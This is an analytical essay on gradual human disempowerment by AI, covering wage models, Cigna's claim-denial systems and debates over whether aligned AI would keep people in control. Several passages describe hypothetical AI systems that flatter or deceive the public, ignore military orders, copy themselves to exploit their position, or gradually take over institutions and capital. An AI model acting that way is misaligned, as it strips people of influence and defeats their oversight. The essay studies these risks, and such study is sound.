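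In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records. They found that the average effects of AI chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero. The two results can both be right, since a company can stop hiring beginners without changing anything for the people it already employs. Both are also out of date, because they mostly describe people using chatbots, not the AI agents of 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

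### Wages as automation nears completion

Steady wages today would be only modestly reassuring, because in some growth models wages rise for most of the transition to AGI and then collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model work as tasks that differ in complexity, with automation moving from the simpler ones to the harder ones. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to growth in the supply of machines.

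A much simpler model than theirs gives the same pattern. Suppose production takes many equally important tasks, and machines can do a fraction *a* of them. There are *K* machines per worker, and a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. If spending divides evenly among the tasks, the wage is

w = (K(1 − a)/a)^a

until it falls to 1, which is what a worker could produce with no machines at all. After that it stays at 1, because people and machines are interchangeable.

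| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 9 machines per worker | Wage with 99 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.55 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 9.95 |
| 70% | 2.57 | 13.78 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 13.03 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 8.65 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first because machines produce plenty of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages later fall as too many people compete for the few tasks left. With 9 machines per worker, the wage is back at its starting level when people still have a tenth of the tasks to themselves. More machines make wages peak higher and fall later, but don't prevent the fall. Labor's share of income declines from the start, even while wages triple, so a falling share doesn't show whether wages are still rising or have begun to fall.

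In Korinek and Suh's scenarios where machines learn to do everything within 5 or 20 years, wages rise and then collapse. A chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by their simulations, also shows wages collapsing before automation is complete. This result assumes that machines can eventually do everything people can do. Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do. Wage data from the early years can't show which case we are in, because wages rise at first in both.

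In the example, the wage starts at 1, rises to 3, and then falls back to 1. This two-thirds fall from the peak is consistent with Restrepo's 2025 paper, which finds that total wages in his model end up no lower than they were before AI, because that result compares the final wage with the starting wage rather than the peak. Real workers are already partway down the table, and part of what they earn depends on machines that somebody else owns. Restrepo's minimum protects that part only if workers can keep using those machines on roughly the old terms.

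## Cases that separate the two mechanisms, and how they combine

A health insurer that refuses to pay for a necessary blood test may be following a rule that wrongly classes the test as unnecessary, or it may know the patient needed the test and have no reason to pay for it. The patient gets the same letter either way, so the refusal alone doesn't show which mechanism is at work. Asking what would have to change for the insurer to pay helps tell them apart.

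### Two tests

The measurement test is whether a harm would remain if people could measure everything they care about. In the insurance example, the insurer, its patients and its regulators would all have accurate figures on what each treatment does for each patient, while everyone's motives and bargaining power stayed the same. If the insurer would then pay, a measurement gap caused the refusal.

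The dependence test is whether the harm would remain if the institution still needed people. In the insurer's case, the figures would be as bad as before, but the insurer couldn't operate without the work, money or consent of the people it affects. If it would then pay, the cause was a loss of dependence.

The earlier examples clearly separate the two mechanisms. The police force neglects fraud because the city council can't see it, even though the force needs its officers. The rulers who ignore a strike in an automated economy know exactly what they are refusing, and they would give in if they needed the strikers.

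If either change alone would end the harm, both mechanisms were needed to produce it. If ending the harm would take both changes, each mechanism was enough to produce it on its own. Some harms, such as deaths from a shortage of donor kidneys, would continue after both changes, so neither mechanism explains them.

Accurate figures help patients only if someone with the power to act on them wants to. The measurement test therefore does not assume that every institution is rewarded for exactly what people want. Under that assumption, every harm would count as a measurement gap, because an institution with such a reward would serve people whether or not it needed them. But someone has to set and maintain the reward, and the loss of dependence concerns their reasons for doing so.

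### One insurer in four situations

Suppose an insurer at first depends on staff to decide claims and on premiums from members who can switch to a competitor. Later, software decides the claims, the government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, and members cannot leave. In either period, the insurer may have a bad measure of its work, such as claims closed per hour, or a perfect measure of what its members need.

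| | The insurer needs staff and members | The insurer needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Bad measures | Employees bend rules, complain and quit, and some members leave. Patients suffer, but less than the rules alone would make them. | Software applies the bad rules to every claim, and nobody inside objects. |
| Perfect measures | The insurer pays for useful care and refuses useless care, because it would lose members and staff otherwise. | The insurer knows what every patient needs and has no reason to supply it. |

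When the measures are bad but the staff are human, a nurse might enter a different diagnosis code so that a deserving claim goes through. A doctor might complain to her manager, and another might quit. These actions reduce the damage and give managers a sign that something is wrong, though they don't correct the measure.

The same bad measure does more harm once software does the work. The benefit of a perfect measure then depends on the insurer's owners. If they want members to get good care, they will change the rules as soon as they see the results. Otherwise, better figures only move the insurer into the last cell of the table.

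There, without anyone making a mistake, the insurer might predict that a $300 test would save a member from a broken hip and still refuse to pay for the test, because it can also refuse to pay for treating the hip. If the government wanted to solve this problem, it could use the same figures to pay the insurer by results. The question then is whether the government still needs its citizens.

This insurer's owners might happen to be generous and pay for everything. Its members would then be as healthy as under any other arrangement, and their only loss would be the ability to insist on being covered.

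### What real insurers have done

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, provides cases for three of the cells, although it disputes much of the reporting. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly dashboard with a score for each of them. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. It multiplies the number of cases of each type by the time Cigna allotted to that type, then divides the total by the hours worked.

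Under this formula, a doctor who spends six minutes on each case allotted four minutes scores 67%. Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk losing her job. Correct decisions do not raise the score. In one case, a nurse had recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but Day found that the patient had injured a hip. Catching that error took time, which lowered her score.

Day did roughly what employees do in the first cell. She refused to speed up, asked her managers how they measured quality, appealed to human resources and retired in 2022. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and says that it doesn't tie doctors' pay to denials or to the time they take, and that approving a claim is quicker than denying it. Day and another former Cigna doctor say that denying was quicker, because the nurses had already written the refusal.

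Her first years at Cigna come closest to the case where measures are good and staff are still needed. She joined in 2005, in a North Carolina office where she could walk down the hall to consult a specialist, and she felt no pressure except to decide correctly. When she noticed doctors prescribing an expensive immune treatment to patients it couldn't help, she wrote a policy limiting its use. She says this saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her for it. These are one person's memories, and nobody's measures were perfect, but the example shows that an insurer's financial interest and its patients' interest can coincide.

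The nearest case of bad measures without human judgment is a Cigna system called PXDX. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that it compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna said this description was incorrect and the system was meant to speed up payment. PXDX is more than a decade old and far simpler than modern AI, which shows that the second cell requires little technology.

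In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, even though the test had found a deficiency. Cigna upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

The former executive who designed PXDX says Cigna's only aim was to stop useless tests. If so, an accurate measure of medical need would have prevented that refusal. But some evidence suggests another motive. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it acknowledged in a presentation that patients would have a "negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves. It also estimated that it would save $2.4 million a year, and it added the test. Managers can know that a refusal will annoy patients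 without knowing that it is medically wrong, so the presentation doesn't show whether Cigna was mistaken about medical need or indifferent to it.

Health insurance is a clearer example of the last cell. *Coverage Denials for Pre-Existing Conditions in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (Waxman and Stupak, 2010) found that the four largest for-profit American insurers turned away more than 651,000 applicants, about one in seven, because of their medical history between 2007 and 2009. One company had a list of 425 diagnoses that could lead to a permanent refusal. In another document, the company told insurance brokers that it tried to "win" its bets by accurately assessing each customer's medical risk.

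The insurers could tell who needed care and turned them away for that reason. Better data would have helped them refuse more accurately. They still employed people to do this, so they had stopped needing these customers rather than people in general. They also had a reason other than indifference, since an insurer that accepts everyone at one price may attract mainly sick people and go bankrupt.

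Congress banned the practice in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and the ban took effect for adults in 2014. Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2019), in *Screening in Contract Design*, studied the insurance exchanges that the law created. A scheme called risk adjustment gives money to insurers with sicker members, which makes those members worth insuring. They found that this and a related scheme removed the incentive to avoid most types of patients. For a minority, whom insurers could identify by the drugs they needed, the payments were still too low, and insurers distorted their coverage of those drugs as they would if they wanted to keep such patients away.

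The two mechanisms are hard to separate in this case. Regulators used a measure of sickness to make insurers want patients they would otherwise have avoided. Where the measure was wrong, insurers again did not want those patients. An insurer's need for a patient can therefore depend on a formula, and an error in that formula is a measurement gap.

### Reading the two texts against the tests

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents its argument as six claims, and claims 2 and 3 cover explicit control, implicit alignment and how both weaken. Neither depends on a measure being bad, so both could be true of an insurer that understood its patients perfectly.

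Claim 4 of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that where economies and states already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively. This is close to the mechanism Christiano described in 2019, and it doesn't require anyone to become unnecessary. For example, a tobacco company could keep all its workers and use AI to sell more cigarettes.

The tobacco company also shows why claim 4 isn't quite the same as the measurement gap. Doctors have measured the harm from smoking thoroughly, and selling cigarettes is still profitable. Christiano's mechanism covers only incentives that rest on a mistake. Accurate figures would remove those, but they would leave the incentives that exist because one person profits while another gets hurt.

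The paper comes close to his mechanism again when it discusses culture. It warns that AI could produce and test cultural material so quickly that the results are both appealing and deeply harmful. It treats this as a distinct risk that would exist even if AI systems were still optimizing for human engagement. In this case culture still depends on people's attention as much as ever, but attention is a poor measure of what is good for them.

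The paper's account of its predecessors supports keeping the mechanisms apart. It quotes Christiano's post among related work, but it describes a different scenario as matching its own, from a 2023 classification of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In that scenario, automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they have no reason, as producers or sellers, to protect human well-being. The problem in this scenario is a loss of dependence on people and doesn't involve a bad measure.

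Christiano's *What failure looks like* also includes part of the other mechanism, the loss of dependence on people, since human reasoning gradually loses its role in steering society. The loss is only partial, because the scenario in Part I could happen while the economy still needs human labor and the state still needs taxes.

If people could measure every goal, trial and error would outperform human reasoning at everything, so human reasoning would lose its importance even faster. But the optimizers would then be pursuing what people want, and most of the harm described in Part I would disappear. The remaining harm would be that people no longer decided things for themselves. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake would say the measures were incomplete until they included it.

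Part I also describes institutions that still have some use for people. Its police and financial advisers work hard to deceive the public and investors, which would make little sense if those people's money, votes and opinions didn't matter.

This suggests that people can roughly tell which mechanism is affecting them by whether AI systems flatter them, which points to a measurement gap, or neglect them, which points to a loss of dependence. The signs can mislead, because a company might train its AI system on customer satisfaction and leave it running long after the company stopped needing the customers' money. The system would keep flattering customers because their ratings still counted toward its score.

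The contrast is clearest in the case of an automated army. Making the army more obedient would solve the problem in Part II of Christiano's post, where military leaders may issue an order and find that their machines ignore it. But it would worsen the problem in the 2025 paper, where the danger is that machines obey an order human soldiers would have refused.

### Where the line blurs

Both tests assume that people's wants stay fixed while the institutions around them change, but AI advisers could change what people want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system. It measures disempowerment by comparing how well the person could have achieved their original goals alone with how well they achieve them with the adviser.

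The paper describes two ways a person can lose control. In the first, "goals intact and hands tied", they want the same things as before but can secure less by their own choices as the adviser's influence grows. In the second, "hands free and aim moved", they can still act, but the relationship has changed what they are trying to do. The paper formalizes only the first and leaves the second to future work.

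The second case is harder for the measurement test. Suppose an insurer's friendly assistant gradually persuades members that they never wanted much treatment, and an accurate survey then finds that they are satisfied. The members have lost a great deal by the standard of what they wanted before, but nothing by the standard of what they want now. We cannot decide which of these wants should count by improving the measurement.

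### How needing people limits a bad measure

Before PXDX, refusing a claim on medical grounds took the time of a nurse and a doctor. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper. This protected Cigna's patients, although nobody had designed it to. For the nerve test, Cigna expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each review had cost $200, the company would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million.

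The same goes for the 300,000 refusals in two months. At four minutes each, the time Cigna's dashboard allotted to a request for advance approval, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. The dashboard went to only slightly more than 70. As long as a refusal required a doctor's attention, a bad rule could affect only as many patients as the doctors had time for.

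People can also resist a measure, sometimes successfully. In 2022 the pharmacy chain Walgreens stopped using speed in its pharmacists' performance reviews after some of them alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes. Pharmacists were hard to replace at the time, which probably helped. Day made a similar complaint to Cigna, without success.

People who can't stop a harm can still expose it. Much of what the public knows about PXDX comes from former Cigna doctors and executives who talked to reporters. A fully automated insurer would have few former employees to talk. It might have excellent records instead, and investigators can obtain records, as Waxman and Stupak's committee did when it got 68,000 pages of documents from the four insurers. But someone first has to suspect that the records are worth requesting.

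A bad measure can weaken this protection. Doctors who take time over difficult cases get low scores, and eventually they leave or learn to work faster. An insurer could end up with a fully human staff that no longer acts as a check.

A measurement gap can also cause a loss of dependence by speeding up the replacement of people. If a dashboard counts cases closed but not errors caught, software that closes cases in a second and catches no errors looks like a pure saving. Some of what people contribute to an institution is even harder to measure, such as the chance that an official will refuse an unjust order. Managers who decide what to automate by comparing measured costs will give that up without noticing that they had it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar process, in which institutions that chase attention come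 to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, though its evidence comes from a simulation.

Requiring a human signature doesn't by itself restore the old dependence on people. Many states already required a doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds, but Cigna needed the doctors' licenses and little of their judgment. Its lawyers accepted the PXDX system, in which doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

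### How flattering measures hide a loss of influence

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. Suppose that half of an insurer's refusals are wrong, that 5% of patients appeal whether the refusal was right or wrong, and that all justified appeals succeed and the rest fail. The insurer then reverses 2.5% of its refusals and can truthfully report that 97.5% stood, although half were wrong. That percentage rises if appealing becomes harder and fewer patients do it.

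A current Medicare trial called WISeR uses a measure with some of this weakness. Medicare is the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, run by an agency called CMS. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, private companies review requests for certain treatments and receive a share of the spending they prevent by refusing requests that don't meet Medicare's rules. They lose the payment if an appeal succeeds. If the patient gives up, the company is paid the same for a wrong refusal as for a right one, unless someone catches the error another way.

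CMS has tried to make sure that someone does. It audits the companies' decisions, cuts their payments for inaccuracy or delay, and requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The digital rights group EFF objects that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and that the companies still have a financial incentive to refuse. Counting refusals also misses the burden that delays put on patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get a back injection that used to take one trip.

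An honest audit can still give too favorable a picture if it examines the wrong thing. Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that UnitedHealth's latest review found only minor problems with how its insurance arm develops medical policies. The review didn't evaluate how the insurer applies those policies, which determines whether a patient gets care.

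Measures of a whole society can mislead in the same way. In the prosperous economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all activity might eventually go into building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people, and it would still count as GDP growth. Satisfaction survey scores could also rise if automated services were quick and polite.

More direct measures of influence also have problems. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposals don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing people in each field to help interpret the numbers.

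Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. This measure would be useful at first, but it is a proxy, and a government that wanted a good score could pass very short laws that left all the details to an AI system.

### Which order of events is worse

The loss of influence does the most damage when people discover it too late to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on AI, or handing over control for a while, is not enough on its own.

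It is worse for measures to become misleadingly favorable before the loss of dependence on people than after it. Suppose people's bargaining power starts to decline in year 4 and is gone by the end of year 8. If the measures become misleading in year 3, people have accurate figures only before the decline starts, and every published number looks excellent during the five years in which they lose their power. If the measures stay accurate until year 9, people can see the decline and have up to five years to use the power they still have. By year 10 the two societies may look identical, with weak citizens and misleading statistics, but only the second had a warning while its citizens could still act on it.

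One could object that it should be better for bad measures to come first, because they are easier to fix than a loss of dependence. This is true of measures that make people angry. In a 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey, 21% of privately insured working-age Americans reported that they or a family member had been denied coverage. A family with an unexpected bill knows that something is wrong without seeing any statistics. Congress banned insurers from refusing people with pre-existing conditions when its members needed the votes of those who had been refused or feared they would be. An early failure that hurts people may even help, because it gives them a reason to demand better rules while lawmakers still have to listen.

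A measure that keeps people content gives them no reason to replace it. They could still do so for several years, but by the time they want to, they may no longer have the power.

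## Whether well-aligned AI would prevent the loss of dependence

Misleading statistics would matter much less if everyone had an honest and very capable AI adviser. In the example of the two societies, such an adviser could tell people in year 4 that their bargaining power was starting to decline, whatever the published numbers looked like. It couldn't make the government need them again, but it might help them keep explicit control, and then being needed would matter less. If so, the loss of dependence is dangerous mainly when AI is misaligned. But if advisers can't help people keep that control, people could solve intent alignment and still lose control of their society.

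A weaker conclusion is that most people would lose power while a few gained it. A stronger one is that everyone would lose power, including presidents and the owners of AI companies. Arguments for one conclusion often don't support the other. Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson, two of the 2025 paper's main critics, take the weaker conclusion seriously but doubt the stronger one.

### The case that aligned AI is enough

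In the comments under the paper's announcement, Greenblatt assumes that developers have solved intent alignment for individual AI systems and that aligned systems cost little more than others. Given this, he expects people to ask their AI what would happen under various ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any plan that it predicts would end with people losing all control. People could also have AI systems represent their interests inside the organizations they control. He expects people to keep roughly their share of the world's resources, even when competing with rivals who hand everything over to AI.

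This last expectation relies on the "strategy-stealing assumption", which Christiano described in 2019. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games like tic-tac-toe can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

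Christiano's assumption is much looser than the proof. He assumes that an aligned AI system could gain influence for the people it serves by using any strategy that an equally capable system with its own goals could use for itself. If those people start with 90% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 90% of the long-run influence. They don't need to know yet how they want to use it. Christiano had in mind an instruction to make money and keep the owner in control of it, rather than one to start a car company.

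One way the assumption can fail is through the measurement gap, which gives an advantage to people whose goals are easy to check. Solving intent alignment would remove much of this problem for AI systems, though companies and ministries might still favor whatever they can count.

The assumption can also fail when the two sides could lose more than their share. One critic gives the example of a game in which A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both sides lose everything. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if B also passes, each side has a 50% chance of winning. Both sides value winning at 3. B values any other outcome at 0, but A values a win for B at 2 because it finds B's plans for the world acceptable.

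If B gets its turn, it will press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A lost because it cared more than B about avoiding a disaster, even though it had the same button and moved first. A perfectly aligned adviser would correctly have told A to surrender.

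### Who would get the income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson first considers income. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the data centers and factories, so all income will go to people unless AI systems can own property. He also sees no reason why competition would push people to give AI systems their own capital, since a human owner can compete at full speed by letting an AI system invest unsupervised. He adds that if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

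Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson concludes that wealth would become very concentrated. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes a related argument, in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and so earns the same rate of return. Each person's share of the world's wealth would then stay fixed from the time AI took over the work. Even if the economy grew a thousandfold and made families with modest savings very rich, families with no savings would still have none.

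*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labor would also make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. This argument supports only the weaker conclusion, at least where the existing powers are human.

The main reply to the capital argument is *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares humanity's position with that of Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Although the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, they were minor players at best within 100 to 200 years. Much of the growth came from new firms that often started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits, so even an aristocrat who bought a little of every established business would have missed that growth.

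By the essay's calculation, if the original owners lose 1% of their share in every round of growth, half of it is gone after 69 rounds. Existing owners keep less than half of the new value in today's economy, by the essay's guess. If they lost half their share each round, it would fall below 1% after 7 rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The original owners could still be much richer than before, because a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy can be worth more every year.

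But the aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were also people. For the same process to disempower everyone, the share people lose has to go to AI systems that keep it for themselves. The essay assumes that independent AI agents exist, and it concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build them instead of agents that follow human wishes. The essay is a strong argument that today's rich may not keep their position, but it mostly doesn't answer Davidson's question about how AI systems come to own anything.

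Duvenaud tried to answer part of it with an example. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice was. Nobody had designed the rules to exclude them from one of the largest creations of wealth in history. He expects AI systems inside such companies to be able to copy themselves and exploit their position quickly. Another commenter objected that the rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people, and Davidson agreed that the example mostly shows how wealth could concentrate among the humans who are allowed to invest.

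Davidson and Duvenaud also disagreed about whether AI systems could save money. Davidson expects competition between easily copied AI workers to push their wages down to about the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to invest. Duvenaud answered that the same reasoning would imply that corporations can't grow, since competition should make their expenses equal their revenue, yet some corporations earn a surplus and turn it into lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of the computers.

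### Owning things without controlling them

Kulveit replies to Davidson that money can belong to people on paper without giving them much say. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces to royal customs collectors of about the 13th century. Kings once had a great deal of say over this revenue and could spend it. The authority still collects it in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to use it.

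One commenter thought English kings lost power through open conflict, rather than through a gradual process that nobody noticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne, so later monarchs had good reason to give way when Parliament peacefully asked them to. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest. Another commenter added that medieval kings had always depended on their nobles' support, so they never had as much power as their formal position suggested.

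The monarchs still show that a legal title can outlast control, however they lost it. Someone who owned shares in a machine economy would rely on courts to enforce their title and on managers to follow their instructions. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* notes that shareholders already have trouble controlling managers, who know more about the company and care more about any single decision. It predicts that the gap between them will grow when AI systems run companies in industries that their owners don't understand. But knowing more wouldn't give AI managers a reason to disobey the shareholders if they were fully aligned with them. So this part of the argument holds only if the AI managers are somewhat misaligned or serve the company instead of its owners.

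Whether property would stay safe depends on the state. Duvenaud points out that a worker whose savings disappear can start again, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. If everyone lives on investments or state payments, a single bad law could do permanent harm. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the same worry, that support for people will be fragile once their labor has little value, but think it may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor it doesn't consider very valuable, especially the elderly.

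This is a fair point against the claim that states only look after people they need. It is weaker evidence about a state that needs nobody, because today's pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Trammell and Ho also describe how support could continue without workers. Each rich person would pay taxes because the others would punish anyone who cheated, and they would punish cheats to avoid being punished themselves. But nothing guarantees that the rich would keep including everyone else in the arrangement.

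### Whose wishes the AI follows

Kulveit's other main reply is that powerful AI systems will serve institutions, and institutions serve people less than they seem to. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation is often more like its servant. An AI aligned with a ministry, for example, could pursue a larger budget and a wider remit for it while the minister signed whatever the AI produced.

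Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI system with something like a nonprofit's mission statement would cause trouble, but he doubted that people would do it, because they could first ask their AI where each arrangement would lead. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see what was coming and change the system's goals, or why a system truly aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

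Kulveit answered with a dilemma about whom the US government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the state in general, people end up approving decisions they no longer make. If they serve particular people, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight. The second outcome would be terrible, but it would leave at least one person in power, so only the first supports the stronger conclusion that everyone loses power.

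An AI system could fall between these two options by answering to a legislature and courts as well as a president, as human officials already do. It is hard to decide what the system should do when these principals disagree, and that decision would distribute a great deal of power.

Two other works describe risks from the people an aligned AI would serve. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity would pursue bad outcomes if its controllers had thoughtless or malicious goals, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. *Extreme power concentration* warns that even if alignment is solved, AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any in the past.

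Ordinary citizens might not get fully aligned AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud notes that almost everyone agrees AI shouldn't help terrorists build bombs. But governments would also have to decide whether it may help citizens organize a very effective protest. He expects the government to have systems that do whatever it says, and everyone else to get "hobbled civilian versions". This disparity would undermine Greenblatt's hope that everyone will have good representation, though it wouldn't explain how the government's own leaders lose power.

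### Advice that people ignore or can't use

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that good advice would be enough even for those who can get it. Under what he calls "conservation of wisdom", an AI that follows its user's preferences can't add wisdom that the user rejects. A leader who dislikes bad news can choose a more agreeable system or tell the current one to stop bringing up the subject, and an obedient system will comply. Duvenaud made the same point to Davidson by asking why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today.

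Davidson thinks this matters more for some dangers than for others. People would presumably want to be told if everyone were about to die. They might be less interested in hearing that the future would be comfortable but much worse than it could have been, or that their own influence would fade over several decades. Relative disempowerment is therefore harder to prevent through advice than absolute disempowerment.

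Good advice can also fail to help. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, Duvenaud said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it was easy, people might be fine, but if it was hard, they could foresee a bad outcome and still end up in it. He told 80,000 Hours that people could see the First World War coming and that some of their efforts to prevent it made it more likely. Clickbait is a less dramatic example. Its producers know what they are doing, and many viewers regret watching it, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Giving every producer an aligned AI wouldn't change that.

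Davidson finds this hard to believe of the people running the leading states and AI companies. There might be only dozens of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could tell them that their current course led to disaster. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because someone who cheats can expect to suffer for it later.

Krueger gave two reasons why even these people might fail. First, cooperation produces gains, but there is no obviously fair way to divide them, so negotiations can break down. Second, some leaders may knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it becomes for anyone else to keep up without one. This second reason is one of the better arguments that alignment might not save everyone, because it doesn't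 require any AI system to mislead anybody. It does require the most powerful people in the world to care very little about what happens after they are gone, which is more plausible if they expect to die than if AI greatly extends their lives.

### Two teams in a race

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Krueger illustrated the argument about competition with a simple model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and their AI. After a week, the team with more power survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge of it. B's condition restricts what its AI can do, and in a close race even a small restriction could decide the result.

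Greenblatt changed two of the assumptions. He had B's people ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible on average, because demanding certainty might take a lot of resources. He also gave B a random head start of between −3 and 3 months, with every value equally likely, so that a tiny handicap wouldn't decide the outcome.

If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does. It lets B's people decide how to use the resources, and it uses a tiny fraction of those resources to keep them alive. B therefore loses almost nothing and wins almost 50% of the time.

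If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month of extra work would give B a 50% chance of success. After losing a month, B is ahead only if its head start was more than one month, which covers 2 of the 6 months in the range. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

or about a third of what it was before. Greenblatt's point was that this loss comes from failing to solve alignment and from A's people not caring about control, so it isn't a separate problem of gradual disempowerment.

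In the same example, the race discourages caution. Spending a second month on alignment would halve B's chance of being ahead, from 2/6 to 1/6. It would therefore be worth doing only if it more than doubled the chance of success, which is impossible when that chance is already 50%.

The model also mixes the two conclusions. In Greenblatt's good case, B's people keep control, but they are a single team and everyone else loses. The "almost 50%" is the chance that this team ends up in power. If A wins, whether humans stay in charge depends on A's people having thought to ask for that. The model therefore supports Greenblatt's view that solved alignment lets *some* people keep power, but it gives little reassurance that the other eight billion would keep theirs.

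### A one-time cost or a permanent one

Greenblatt and Krueger mainly disagree about whether B faces a one-time or a continuing disadvantage. Greenblatt thinks it is one-time, because AI systems that are aligned well enough will help keep their successors aligned. Krueger expects B to be at a disadvantage for as long as it keeps people in charge.

To compare a one-time cost with a permanent one, suppose A and B start with equal resources and A grows by 30% a year. With the one-time cost, B gives up 10% of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A. With the permanent cost, B gives up nothing at the start but grows by only 27% a year.

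| Years after the start | B's share with a one-time cost | B's share with a permanent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 44% |
| 50 | 47% | 24% |
| 100 | 47% | 9% |
| 200 | 47% | 1% |

For the first four years, the permanent cost looks like the better deal. B's people also keep getting richer throughout, so they might see little reason to worry.

One of Davidson's arguments supports Greenblatt's view. He expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems start out reasonably well aligned, he expects them to make progress and their better-aligned successors to make more. If they are badly misaligned, the result is an ordinary AI takeover. He therefore thinks a long period with somewhat misaligned systems is unlikely, and a permanent cost would do most of its damage during such a period.

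Krueger told Davidson that his real objection was about technical limits. He expects trade-offs between safety and performance so extreme that people could have a solution to alignment and still not use it, because competitors who skipped it would beat them. Neither has measured the trade-off for systems of this kind, and it could differ between an AI that runs a factory and one that commands an army.

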